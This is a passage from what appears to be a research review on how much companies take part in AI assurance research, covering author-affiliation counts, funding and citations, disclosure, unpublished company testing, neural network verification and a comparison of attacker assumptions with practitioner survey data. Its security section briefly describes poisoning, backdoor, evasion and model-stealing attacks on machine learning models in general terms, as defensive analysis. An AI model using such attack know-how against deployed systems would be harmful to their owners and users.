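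Including smaller companies would raise that figure. Baidu, in tenth place, had 76 articles, and reaching the 40% reported for certification would take about 270 more companies with that many articles each and no papers in common. Some articles also lack affiliation data, which lowers the count, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

These figures do not show a trend. In the edition covering 2018 to 2023, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or around 13,500, had American authors. In the edition covering 2019 to 2024, 11,829 did. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have increased the count, because American output was growing. The underlying data or the classification must have changed between the editions, so Google's apparent fall from first place to seventh is not evidence that it retreated from safety research.

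Industry's measured share also depends on how papers are credited. Among roughly 2,300 safety papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2019 and mid-2026, Google DeepMind led 42 but had authors on 107. Its researchers often co-write or supervise work that other organisations lead, and a count by leading organisation credits those papers to the other organisations.

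OpenAI had authors on 74 of the papers and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies would appear on about 10% of the papers if no paper had authors from more than one of them. Automated matching produced these counts and probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations. The 10% also leaves out other companies, so it is not an estimate for industry as a whole.

### A baseline for AI research

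Whether 14% or 40% is low depends on how often companies take part in AI research generally. The cs.AI preprints collected by Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) allow a comparison under the same any-author rule. Of the 28,370 papers from 2025 that they could classify, 18,335 had only academic affiliations, 2,594 had only company affiliations and 7,441 had both. Companies therefore took part in 10,035 papers, or 35%.

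The same calculation gives 38% for 2021, 39% for 2022, 37% for 2023 and 36% for 2024. The share fell slightly while the number of preprints more than tripled.

The 35% figure excludes papers with unknown affiliations. Dividing these in the same proportions as the hand-checked sample from 2025 gives 36%, but the sample is small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 32% to 41%.

Poleg concludes that company researchers contribute to only a small minority of the articles that OpenAlex assigns to artificial intelligence, a much lower share than in the preprints. Both counts use the same rule, so the difference must come mainly from the kinds of papers covered and from how well the software recognises companies.

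A single overall baseline may also be misleading for a particular field. In *Corporate Participation in AI Research by Topic*, Poleg compared the twelve largest AI topics in OpenAlex between 2016 to 2020 and 2021 to 2025. Company participation varied sharply between topics and did not rise uniformly. Ideally, each branch of assurance would have a baseline from similar work, such as general computer vision for papers on verifying image classifiers.

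The only industry involvement found in software fairness was in mixed papers. The two baselines for the share of mixed papers are 26%, from the classified 2025 preprints, and 9%, from the AAAI and IJCAI papers that Yamauchi and Katsurai studied.

Companies' share of AI model development is a far higher benchmark. UNU, the United Nations University, summarises Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) as showing that industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Companies are under-represented by that standard in every review in the table, but also in AI research as a whole, so the comparison cannot show that assurance has a particular problem.

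### Whether companies are under-represented

Company authors are clearly scarcer in two of the fields than in the preprint baseline, where they appear on 35% of papers. At that rate, about 34 of the 95 software fairness papers would have company authors, including nine with only company authors. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found 13 papers with company authors and none with only company authors. About 57 of the 161 responsible AI studies would have company authors at the same rate, but only about 32 in the review do. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

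For security assurance cases, the same rate would give 18 papers, but Mohamad and colleagues found 12. The review covered only 51 papers, so the gap of six could be due to chance.

The industry shares for certification and software engineering are at or slightly above the baseline. The software engineering share is more reliable because it is based only on affiliations. If about a dozen certification papers had qualified only through grants, the certification share would fall to the level of the preprints, but it would take far more such papers to lower it to the level of fairness research.

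Whether fairness research has a high or low share of mixed papers depends on the baseline. Its share is 14%, about half the share among recent preprints but about one and a half times the 9% at AAAI and IJCAI. The conferences are the better match in one respect, because Nepomuceno and Petrillo accepted only peer-reviewed papers. But the conference data go back to 2010 and miss some company affiliations, so 9% could be too low a baseline for recent work.

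The effect of the subject is harder to separate from that of the period. The two reviews with shares of about 40% end in 2020, while those with 14% and 20% continue into 2025. Companies might have withdrawn from assurance research in between, but a general withdrawal from AI research cannot explain the gap, because the preprint baseline fell by only about three percentage points from 2021 to 2025. The subject is the more likely explanation, because makers of cars and aircraft have long needed evidence of safety for regulators, whereas the papers on software fairness have no comparable group of companies behind them. A review of certification papers published since 2020, using the same counting rule, would test this directly.

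Industry's overall share could fall even if companies everywhere remained equally active, because AI safety research is growing faster in China and India than in the United States, and Asian papers may still have company authors less often. According to ETO, annual output of AI safety articles grew by 66% in the United States between 2019 and 2024, by 365% in China and by 1,481% in India. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues found that Asian papers had company authors less than half as often as European and North American ones.

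Pooling the four AI reviews gives about 233 industry-involved papers out of 721, or 32%, which is close to the preprint baseline. This average means little because it depends on which fields the reviews happen to cover and how many papers each one includes, and because the certification and engineering collections probably share some papers.

Companies are under-represented as authors in only some areas of this research. They were well represented in research on certification and software engineering up to 2020. In recent work on software fairness and responsible AI, they are under-represented compared with their share of preprints, though the evidence for fairness is weaker when the comparison is with conference papers. Their share of AI safety research, as ETO defines it, appears to be low, but so does their share of AI articles in OpenAlex. Without percentages for both, it is impossible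 to tell whether their share is lower in safety than in AI as a whole.

The share of industry authors is most uncertain in research on evaluating language models. Two of the reviews end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the later ones cover fairness in software and the work of practitioners. Even a new review could find few company authors if it left out what companies publish only on their own websites.

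## Industry influence through funding, citations and unpublished work

A company can influence a paper even if no author lists it as an affiliation. It may pay for the project, provide computing time, employ a professor one day a week or offer a doctoral student a job. It may also carry out assurance work that it never publishes. Counts of author affiliations miss most of this, so they understate companies' involvement in research.

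### Company money in academic papers

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company funding rather than company employees. They started with 49,811 papers that ten leading AI conferences published between 2018 and 2022. They took the funders' names from Scopus, which extracts them mainly from acknowledgements. The papers and works linked to them by citation named 78,333 funders. One person looked up the names that occurred at least ten times and identified 382 as companies, or 216 after merging variants such as "AWS" and "Amazon Research". A program then added 2,754 rarer names that closely matched one of the 216.

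Of the papers, 4,801 (10%) acknowledged company funding, 25,190 (51%) acknowledged other funding and 19,820 (40%) acknowledged none. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

These shares are minimums because authors sometimes forget to mention funders, the method could miss a company that had funded only a few papers, and free use of a model or dataset may not appear in funding data. Adding the 10% to the share of papers with company authors would also be wrong. Salaried company researchers often need no grant, so some of their papers are probably in the unfunded group.

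An older study, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020), gives a higher figure. It examined almost 11,000 papers from three conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found company names in the acknowledgements of 15% to 20% of purely academic papers. The search would also have counted papers that thanked a colleague at Google, for example, which may explain part of the difference.

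Neither study separates assurance from the rest of AI. The nearest figure comes from Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which, as Gnewuch and Ruas summarise it, found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and societal implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. That literature overlaps with fairness research more than with verification or security.

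### Citations

A method that many researchers cite and reuse can become the standard way to test a system, so citations are another route to influence. Gnewuch and Ruas compared the three groups of papers:

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | Mean age of works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 4.8 years |
| Other | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4.9 years |
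| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 5.0 to 5.1 years |

The medians show a clear advantage for company-funded papers, but the headline result is weaker. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers had an h5-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them from the five years had at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893. This difference in thresholds exaggerates the gap between those two groups.

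Funding type also explains little of the variation in citation counts between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure would be about 1.8%.

They also describe company-funded research as insular and biased towards recent work, but both effects are small. The share of citations that company-funded papers gave to other company-funded papers was only two percentage points above the average for the three groups, and the other two groups favoured papers from their own group more strongly. Company-funded papers cited works that were on average about seven weeks newer than those cited in papers with other funding.

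Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, found that AI papers with company authors received more citations and more attention online. They also review an earlier study of 15,000 conference articles from 2004 to 2016 that found no significant advantage, so the advantage may be recent.

The cause of the citation advantage is unclear. Hagendorff and Meding point out that companies may hire academics whose work is already successful, and the same could be true of the academics they fund. Companies also release popular software and datasets, which researchers cite when they use them. None of these studies tested whether the advantage holds for assurance papers.

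### Double posts and hiring

Affiliation counts also miss company posts that professors leave off their papers. Authors who do list several affiliations seem seldom to include both a university and a company. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis of 22 million articles in which fewer than 5% of such authors listed both, though more than a fifth of the observations in that analysis had unknown affiliations.

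Bosten and Kleinberg's main finding was a conflict of interest in 28% of 58,687 papers on language processing. They counted a conflict whenever a paper had a company author, including authors who worked only for the company, so this figure does not measure double posts either.

Papers that a researcher wrote before moving to industry don't list the later industry affiliation. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues found that 25% of AI researchers at five top-ranked institutions went on to work in industry. Färber and Tampakis report that the same study found that deep learning specialists and researchers with more influential work were more likely to switch. The prospect of such a job could affect what researchers study years earlier, but affiliation data can't show whether it does.

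### What academics say about company money

Interviews can reveal more about such motives. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics, 30 each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, between May 2022 and March 2023. All were affiliated with university research networks that used "AI" to describe their focus.

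Much of the pressure to work with companies came from public funders and universities, which reward applied research with outside partners. An academic's promotion could depend on finding such partners, and insecure contracts led people to move between university and company jobs. Some participants had adjusted their research agendas to match companies' interests, while others reframed their work to seem closer to those interests. Several saw the main risk as companies losing interest in their research.

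Participants in Berman and colleagues' study wanted many people to use their algorithms and datasets, so they worked at a level of abstraction they believed would suit many settings. Berman and colleagues compare this with how technology firms build platforms to work across local contexts. If the comparison is right, closeness to industry may sometimes lead researchers to pay less attention to the details of any one deployment.

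The interviews cannot be used to estimate how common these responses are. Berman and colleagues recruited participants through direct outreach and referrals, and did not report in their extended abstract how many people held each view. They also asked about AI research in general, not assurance.

### Disclosure of conflicts

Readers can take a paper's company ties into account only if they know about them. Hagendorff and Meding found that the share of mixed academic-industry papers grew by 3.6 percentage points a year between 2015 and 2019. Only three of the more than 10,000 papers they examined contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

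NeurIPS, one of the three conferences, introduced a disclosure requirement in 2020. Under its *Main Track Handbook* (2026), accepted papers must list any third-party support for the work during the previous 36 months, including computing hardware and cloud services. Authors must also declare other relevant financial relationships, such as part-time company jobs and lecture fees. Submissions are anonymous, so authors add the statement only after acceptance and reviewers judge the paper without it.

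Bosten and Kleinberg noted in early 2025 that the ACL, the main association for language-processing research, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. By contrast, reviewers of the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) received full disclosure from its authors and checked whether the methods or recommendations favoured the authors' interests.

Journal policies on competing interests do not guarantee disclosure. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, which have such policies. Company employees co-wrote 8% of the articles. The share with a company tie rose to 20% when the researchers counted funding notes, declarations and other statements in the articles. It rose to 49% when they also searched public records for recent employment,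 funding and collaboration with company staff. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a company tie.

The 49% figure may be too low. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic editors, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in public data. However, the most common tie was past collaboration with a company employee, which is much weaker than a salary. The articles concern social media, so the percentages do not carry over to AI assurance. They do show that an author count can miss most articles with industry ties, since it would have found only about one in six of them here.

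Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. Hagendorff and Meding cite work by Cain and colleagues suggesting that people sometimes trust an expert more after hearing about a conflict. Experts who have disclosed one may also feel freer to exaggerate.

### Assurance work that companies do not publish

Companies test their own systems, but outsiders see only part of the results. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Some findings appear in system cards, in which a developer describes a model and reports its test results, but literature reviews can easily miss these documents.

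Counting only papers could greatly understate industry's share of the research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers in one field publish 100 papers in a year, 20 of them with company authors. Companies also carry out another 60 assurance studies of similar size, reporting ten in system cards and keeping 50 internal. Industry's share is 20% of the papers, 27% if the count includes the studies in system cards, and 50% if it also includes the internal studies. Outsiders cannot count the internal studies, so the true share is unknown.

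Published studies are unlikely to be a representative sample of industry research, because a company can publish results on the safeguards that worked and withhold the rest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no research in which Facebook reported an ineffective or harmful attempt to curb hate speech, although it had probably made several.

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, concerns this kind of selection in AI evaluation. BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls "unreliable" AI leaderboard rankings a "crisis"* describes a paper by researchers at Cohere, several universities and other organisations. They reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before its release, and that leading developers could retract poor scores. LM Arena, which runs the leaderboard, denied treating developers unfairly and said the paper contained factual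 errors. Cohere also develops language models, so it competes with the companies its researchers criticised.

Choosing the best score can mislead even when every score is genuine. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best would have been real.

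### The independence argument

According to the complaint's last premise, collaboration with industry need not cost research its independence. The argument against this has four premises of its own:

1. Assurance should give customers, regulators and the public grounds for relying on systems that they cannot check themselves.
2. Companies have a financial interest in favourable findings about their own systems.
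3. Whoever funds researchers, employs them or gives them access can affect which questions they ask.
4. The same people can affect which results appear.

If all four hold, more industry involvement could make assurance research more practical and less trustworthy at the same time.

Most of the evidence that companies influence which questions researchers study comes from outside AI assurance, including the interviews with AI academics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties in social media research were unusually common in studies of how users share misinformation and unusually rare in studies of how platforms work. They acknowledge that this does not prove that funding changed what anyone studied.

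The 2025 perspective by Bak-Coleman and colleagues describes how influence could arise without pressure on any individual. If a company funds only scientists whose existing views and methods suit it, those scientists' careers advance faster than their colleagues', and the field shifts even though everyone in it is honest.

Hagendorff and Meding provide some evidence against a difference in priorities between universities and companies. They searched papers from both for words related to safety, fairness, privacy, security and similar concerns, and the share containing them differed by only about three percentage points. However, a word search cannot distinguish a critical test of a product from a passing mention of privacy.

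Assurance provides more direct evidence that companies can affect which results appear. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with talks in October 2026 about embedded evaluators. These are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to its models and staff. The two people said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

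Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports and redacted only confidential information.

The evidence that industry involvement biases findings comes from other fields, and control over publication does not prove that the published findings are biased. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies without industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. These sources contain no comparable figure for AI assurance, where the size of any bias would depend on who chooses the tests and the model version.

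The argument is therefore a stronger reason for caution about the terms of collaboration than for avoiding companies. A company that lends a model has less opportunity to affect the results if it has no say over the report than if the report needs its approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats full editorial control by the evaluator as a minimum requirement.

### The reply that companies hold what assurance needs

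Defenders of closer collaboration can reply that independent researchers often lack the means to do the work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that frontier companies hold most of the data, logs and model access that evaluation requires. Companies also have staff who know how their systems work and budgets that universities cannot match. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2021, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research.

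Experts in AI safety and ethics interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) broadly saw closer collaboration between sectors as necessary, though several doubted the rigour or neutrality of industry research. The study itself stresses the value of companies' large-scale deployment data and skilled researchers.

The reply is convincing about access, but access does not require company co-authors. It also helps to explain why independence is difficult. Kalkar and colleagues argue that because frontier companies hold the necessary information, they largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. (All four authors work for organisations in the evaluation business, so they have an interest in the matter too.)

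Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was to work inside OpenAI for four months, but that OpenAI could withhold information on security or intellectual-property grounds and would choose which staff the assessors could interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article attributes these terms to Apollo's announcement.

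The reply also treats companies as more alike than they are. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish frontier developers from organisations that use AI built by others, which rarely have the developer's information. A bank that screens loan applications with a purchased model knows its response times, staff skills and regulations, but may be unable to inspect the model. The developer can inspect it but may know little about the bank. A co-author from either company would count as industry, but only the one from the bank would have first-hand knowledge of the bank's deployment constraints.

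## Verification, robustness and security research compared with practice

The complaint's second premise is that much assurance research ignores deployment constraints. Testing this premise for technical methods means comparing the assumptions in papers with the requirements of deployed systems. The review by Tambon and colleagues gives the widest view of verification and robustness research because it recorded the test data used in 217 papers on certifying machine learning. For security, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the access attackers have in research papers with the access companies allow.

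### Test data in certification research

Tambon and colleagues started with 13,464 search results, 11,912 of them from Google Scholar. Many were irrelevant, and removing duplicates and checking titles and abstracts left 1,463 papers. Two reviewers independently applied the inclusion criteria, settled 300 disagreements in meetings and kept 249 papers. They removed 36 after closer reading and added four by following references, bringing the total to 217.

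The reviewers also scored each paper's quality. One criterion was whether the researchers had tried a general method on a transport system, but the reviewers averaged that score with one for the method's potential to help certification. A paper could therefore pass without any transport experiment.

The most common test data were MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, three public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles at 32 by 32, and ImageNet's pictures are generally 256 by 256. Tambon and colleagues attribute the popularity of MNIST and CIFAR to their low resolution, which shortens experiments and reduces the computation the networks need. An MNIST image holds 784 values, whereas one full-HD colour frame from a car's camera would hold about 6.2 million.

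Only about a fifth of the datasets came from aviation or driving, although the search required a transport term. If that figure comes from the review's chart of datasets, it may undercount driving research, because driving had no standard dataset and the chart leaves out any dataset that appeared in three papers or fewer. About 40% of the papers had industry involvement, but the review does not report whether those papers used more realistic data than the rest.

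Researchers also often evaluated particular methods with simple tests. To evaluate a detector of unfamiliar inputs, they typically trained a network on one public dataset and checked whether the detector rejected images from another. This differs from the problem a detector faces in a car, where it has to cope with snow on the lens. Tambon and colleagues found little work that tried such detectors in real safety-critical settings. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, researchers usually demonstrated safety guarantees on toy problems or simple control tasks.

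Most of the 14 papers that proposed a direct route to certification adapted existing tools, such as the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 or the structured safety arguments that engineers already write for other systems. Some proposed surrounding the network with a monitor that switches to a backup when something goes wrong, so that only the monitor would need certification. This helps only if the monitor is easier to certify than the network. Tambon and colleagues found few or no detailed case studies in this group, so most of these papers identified the constraints of real vehicles, or designed for them, but did not test under them.

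The review covers standards only up to 2021, shortly after the European Union Aviation Safety Agency released its first guidance on machine learning for consultation. Readers therefore cannot rely on it for what regulators now ask of manufacturers.

### Why proofs about small networks may not carry over

Formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given set, including untested ones. The usual test case in the reviewed papers was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still include it in their annual contest between verification programs. Their version has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, the simple units that make up a network. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs score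 the possible turns. A verification program might try to prove that the network never advises a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away.

A verifier can begin by calculating the range of values that each layer of the network could produce, but these ranges can be too wide if it treats related values as independent. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One calculation adds them and another subtracts x₂ from x₁, so each result lies between −2 and 2. The two results add up to 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a verifier that treats them as independent will put their sum between −4 and 4. If the safe limit is 3, that verifier cannot prove the network is safe, even though it is.

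More precise methods track how each value depends on the inputs and, where the ranges are still too wide, split the problem into cases. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When the input set allows both outcomes, the verifier may have to examine each separately. Twenty such neurons can produce about a million combinations (2²⁰), and 300 about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid examining most of these combinations, but every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

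Large networks also exhaust memory. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores its own calculations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two graphics processors. One version halved peak memory but produced much looser ranges in deeper networks. The second left the ranges unchanged and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. They used this second version to complete a proof for a network that classifies CIFAR-100 images. They also found that such proofs used the most memory for extra values the verifier stores for each neuron, which their method does not divide between processors.

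The 2026 contest covered a wide range of network sizes:

| Test case | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | Regular |
| Vision transformer | Classifying small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Extended |
| Collins Aerospace component life | Predicting when aircraft parts will wear out | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Regular |
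| Traffic signs | Recognising road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Extended |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Regular |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying larger images | 138 million | about 150,000 | Extended |

VGGNet16 has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network and about 30,000 times as many inputs. A test case enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it. The vision transformer, the traffic-sign networks, VGGNet16 and an object detector received too few votes and went into the extended track. Inclusion in the contest does not mean that any verifier succeeded on a network. The regular track had 16 test cases and the extended track had nine, the same numbers that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported for the previous year in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition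 (VNN-COMP 2025)*, although the number of teams rose from eight to eleven.

Even the more modern designs in the contest are simplified. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, use a substitute for one of the standard operations, and are right on only about 60% of unaltered images. The object detector is based on YOLOv2, but it has a much smaller network in place of the main part and takes input of only 52 by 52 pixels. A proof about either simplified network would not apply to the original, because changing the layers or weights changes the function that the verifier analysed.

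Verification depends as much on the set of inputs as on the network. ACAS Xu's five inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation as a set of numerical ranges. No comparable description exists for "every image that contains a pedestrian". Verifiers of image networks therefore usually start from one photograph and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's answer. The CIFAR-100 test uses 100 photographs per network and allows 100 seconds per photograph. At that limit, checking one hour of video from a camera that records 20 frames a second could take 83 days, and the proofs would cover only those frames and small changes to them.

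Some test cases describe changes in physical terms. One involves a robot's camera moving slightly in a room, but its example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Another attaches a second network that generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, which reduces the inputs to five even when the combined network has 68 million parameters. The proof then covers only the images the generator can produce, and these may not include the unusual ones that cause accidents.

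A proof may also fail to match the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues had to specify one software version and platform for checking claimed counterexamples, because results close to a decision boundary could change with the order of operations. A car's chip may round differently from both the contest's computer and the verifier.

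A proof about a small network can still be useful. If the aircraft runs the same network that was verified, and the proven property covers the situations the network will meet, its small size is an advantage. The problem arises when a paper presents a result on a small network as evidence about a large perception system.

### Attackers in papers and in companies

Security researchers face a similar choice when they decide what an attacker can do. Grosse and colleagues examined six kinds of attack:

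- *Poisoning* alters training data to make a model worse.
- A *backdoor* makes the model misbehave when it sees a chosen trigger.
- *Evasion* alters an input so that a working model misjudges it.
- *Model stealing* copies a model by studying its answers.
- *Membership inference* reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.
- *Attribute inference* extracts other properties of the training data.

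Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in companies, and 201 of them answered every question. About half had models in production. A third worked in firms with fewer than 50 employees and 28% in firms with more than 1,000. Grosse and colleagues asked what a third party could see or change, and compared the answers with the assumptions listed in published reviews of attack research. The percentages below include people who left a question unanswered, about a fifth of the sample for the questions on training data and queries.

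| Attack | What the papers assume | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 13 of 17 papers alter 10% to 30% of the training data | At most 10.7% took that share of their data from public sources; 30.3% took none |
| Backdoor | 20 of 32 papers alter 10% to 30% of the training data | 4.7% let outsiders reach both training data and model inputs |
| Evasion with full knowledge | The attacker can see the model and submit inputs | 4.1% allowed both |
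| Evasion through queries | 8 of 11 papers need 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% set a limit in that range |
| Model stealing | 26 of 40 papers need more than 1,000 queries | 8.5% set a limit above 1,000; about 16% set none |
| Membership inference | The attacker can submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% allowed both |
| Attribute inference | The attacker can see the model's parameters | 4.8% allowed it |

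All six attacks were possible against some of the companies' systems, but papers often assumed that attackers could do more than these systems allowed. Companies most often let outsiders submit queries and see the answers (32.8%) or gave them no access at all (25.1%). The training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases and the model in 75.5%.

Matching the query ranges exaggerates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000 or sets no limit. A better measure is the share of systems that allow at least as many queries as the attack needs. About 29% of respondents allowed 100 queries or more, and about 24% allowed 1,000 or more, so reducing the queries an attack needs from 1,000 to 100 would raise this share by only about five percentage points. Another 16% allowed some queries but fewer than 100, so attacks that need well below 100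 could add up to 16 points more. This supports Grosse and colleagues' advice to study attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

The figures on training data may instead understate the mismatch. Grosse and colleagues used the share of data from public sources as a proxy for how much an attacker could alter. If a company takes 20% of its training data from the web, an attacker could alter that full 20% only by controlling every page the company uses. Even when a company keeps its final dataset closed, an attacker can still tamper with public sources or borrowed models. Almost half the respondents (48.1%) further trained someone else's model on their own data, a situation that 12 of the 32 backdoor papers studied.

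Research often used larger data than practitioners did. None of the common combinations of input size and dataset size among respondents resembled ImageNet. More than half the respondents worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 values, a range that includes MNIST images, which have 784. A dataset like MNIST can match a company's system in size but differ from it in every other way, including who has a reason to attack it.

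Only 11% of respondents said their application was not time-critical at all, and 35.8% needed results in real time. A defence that needs many runs per input, like the car's detector in the earlier example, could be too slow for many of these applications.

These percentages are less precise than their margin of error of about 6% implies, because that margin applies to a random sample. Grosse and colleagues instead recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and mostly reached people in Europe and North America. Respondents could report only the forms of access they knew about, so the true exposure may be greater. The survey also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about products built on another company's language model.

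*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, found that evasion and poisoning do happen in practice. Respondents seemed to worry more about ordinary security problems, such as stolen resources and weak access control. When they dismissed an attack on machine learning as irrelevant, it was often because the way they had deployed the model made the attack infeasible, which helps explain why access matters so much.

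### How an unrealistic attacker misdirects defences

A defence responds to a particular attacker, so a mistaken assumption about the attacker can carry over into the defence. In an invented example, a bank uses a model to block fraudulent payments and limits each customer to 50 attempted payments a day. Researchers have published an attack that makes 1,000 attempts within an hour to find a fraudulent payment the model will accept. Others then build a detector that blocks any account that makes 200 similar attempts in one day, and it stops the published attack every time.

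The detector never triggers at the bank because no account can make more than 50 attempts in a day. A realistic attacker would train a substitute model on similar data, find a payment that fools the substitute and submit that payment to the bank once. The bank has bought a defence that adds cost and delay to every transaction and does not stop this attack. If it also reports that its model withstood the standard attack, its customers and regulator may trust the model more than the test justifies.

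A defense can also fail if its designers misjudge how much of the training data an attacker will alter. A filter designed for data in which 20% of records are altered may look for a large cluster of unusual entries and miss an attack that changes only one record in 200.

Researchers have good reason to assume a powerful attacker. If a model withstands someone who knows its parameters and can query it without limit, it should also withstand someone who knows less and uses the same kind of attack. Companies can also change their access rules quickly, and Grosse and colleagues themselves warn that a security assessment should not depend on easily altered settings such as query limits.

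The argument works best when the defence succeeds. When researchers cannot stop the powerful attacker, the result does not show a company how much protection it has against a weaker one, or help it decide whether to spend its money on the model or on access control. Papers could address both problems by reporting results for several levels of access.

### The case for simplified settings

Researchers reuse the same small problems mainly so that they can compare methods. If every research group verified a different company's confidential network, nobody could tell whether a better result came from a better method or an easier network. In the 2026 contest, the organisers ran all the programs on machines of equal cost and allowed at most six hours for each set of tasks. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing.

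Artificial tasks can also expose faulty verifiers. When a verifier classifies a large network as safe and no other program finds a counterexample, researchers usually have no independent way to check the result. One of the contest's test cases turns 100 logic formulas with known answers into networks, so any wrong answer reveals an error in the verifier.

Basic methods also often come before usable ones. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for the contest's largest type of CIFAR-100 network, which has nearly 300 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. They extended software that other researchers had developed and compared on smaller problems. Even *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), an introduction focused on theoretical possibilities and limits, treats the ability to handle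 large networks as essential.

Small networks can also be useful. One test case in the contest classifies sentences with a network of about 4,000 parameters, and its proposers suggest that such a network could screen user input before it reaches a larger language system. Verifying the filter is much easier than verifying the whole system, but the proof does not cover the separate model that first converts each sentence into numbers.

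This defence is persuasive for early research, but test cases can stop being useful over time. According to one of the contest's newer entries, many established tasks cannot distinguish between modern verifiers because they have become too easy or remain too hard. Scores on these tasks are also poor estimates of a verifier's success in practice, because the proposers often remove images that a simple method can already verify. Tambon and colleagues likewise consider MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet acceptable for introducing new ideas but of limited value for judging whether a method suits a car or an aircraft.

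Companies can make shared tests more realistic without writing the papers. To bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together, the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace contributed the networks that predict component wear. None of the contest report's nine authors lists the company as an employer.

### Evidence of progress towards use

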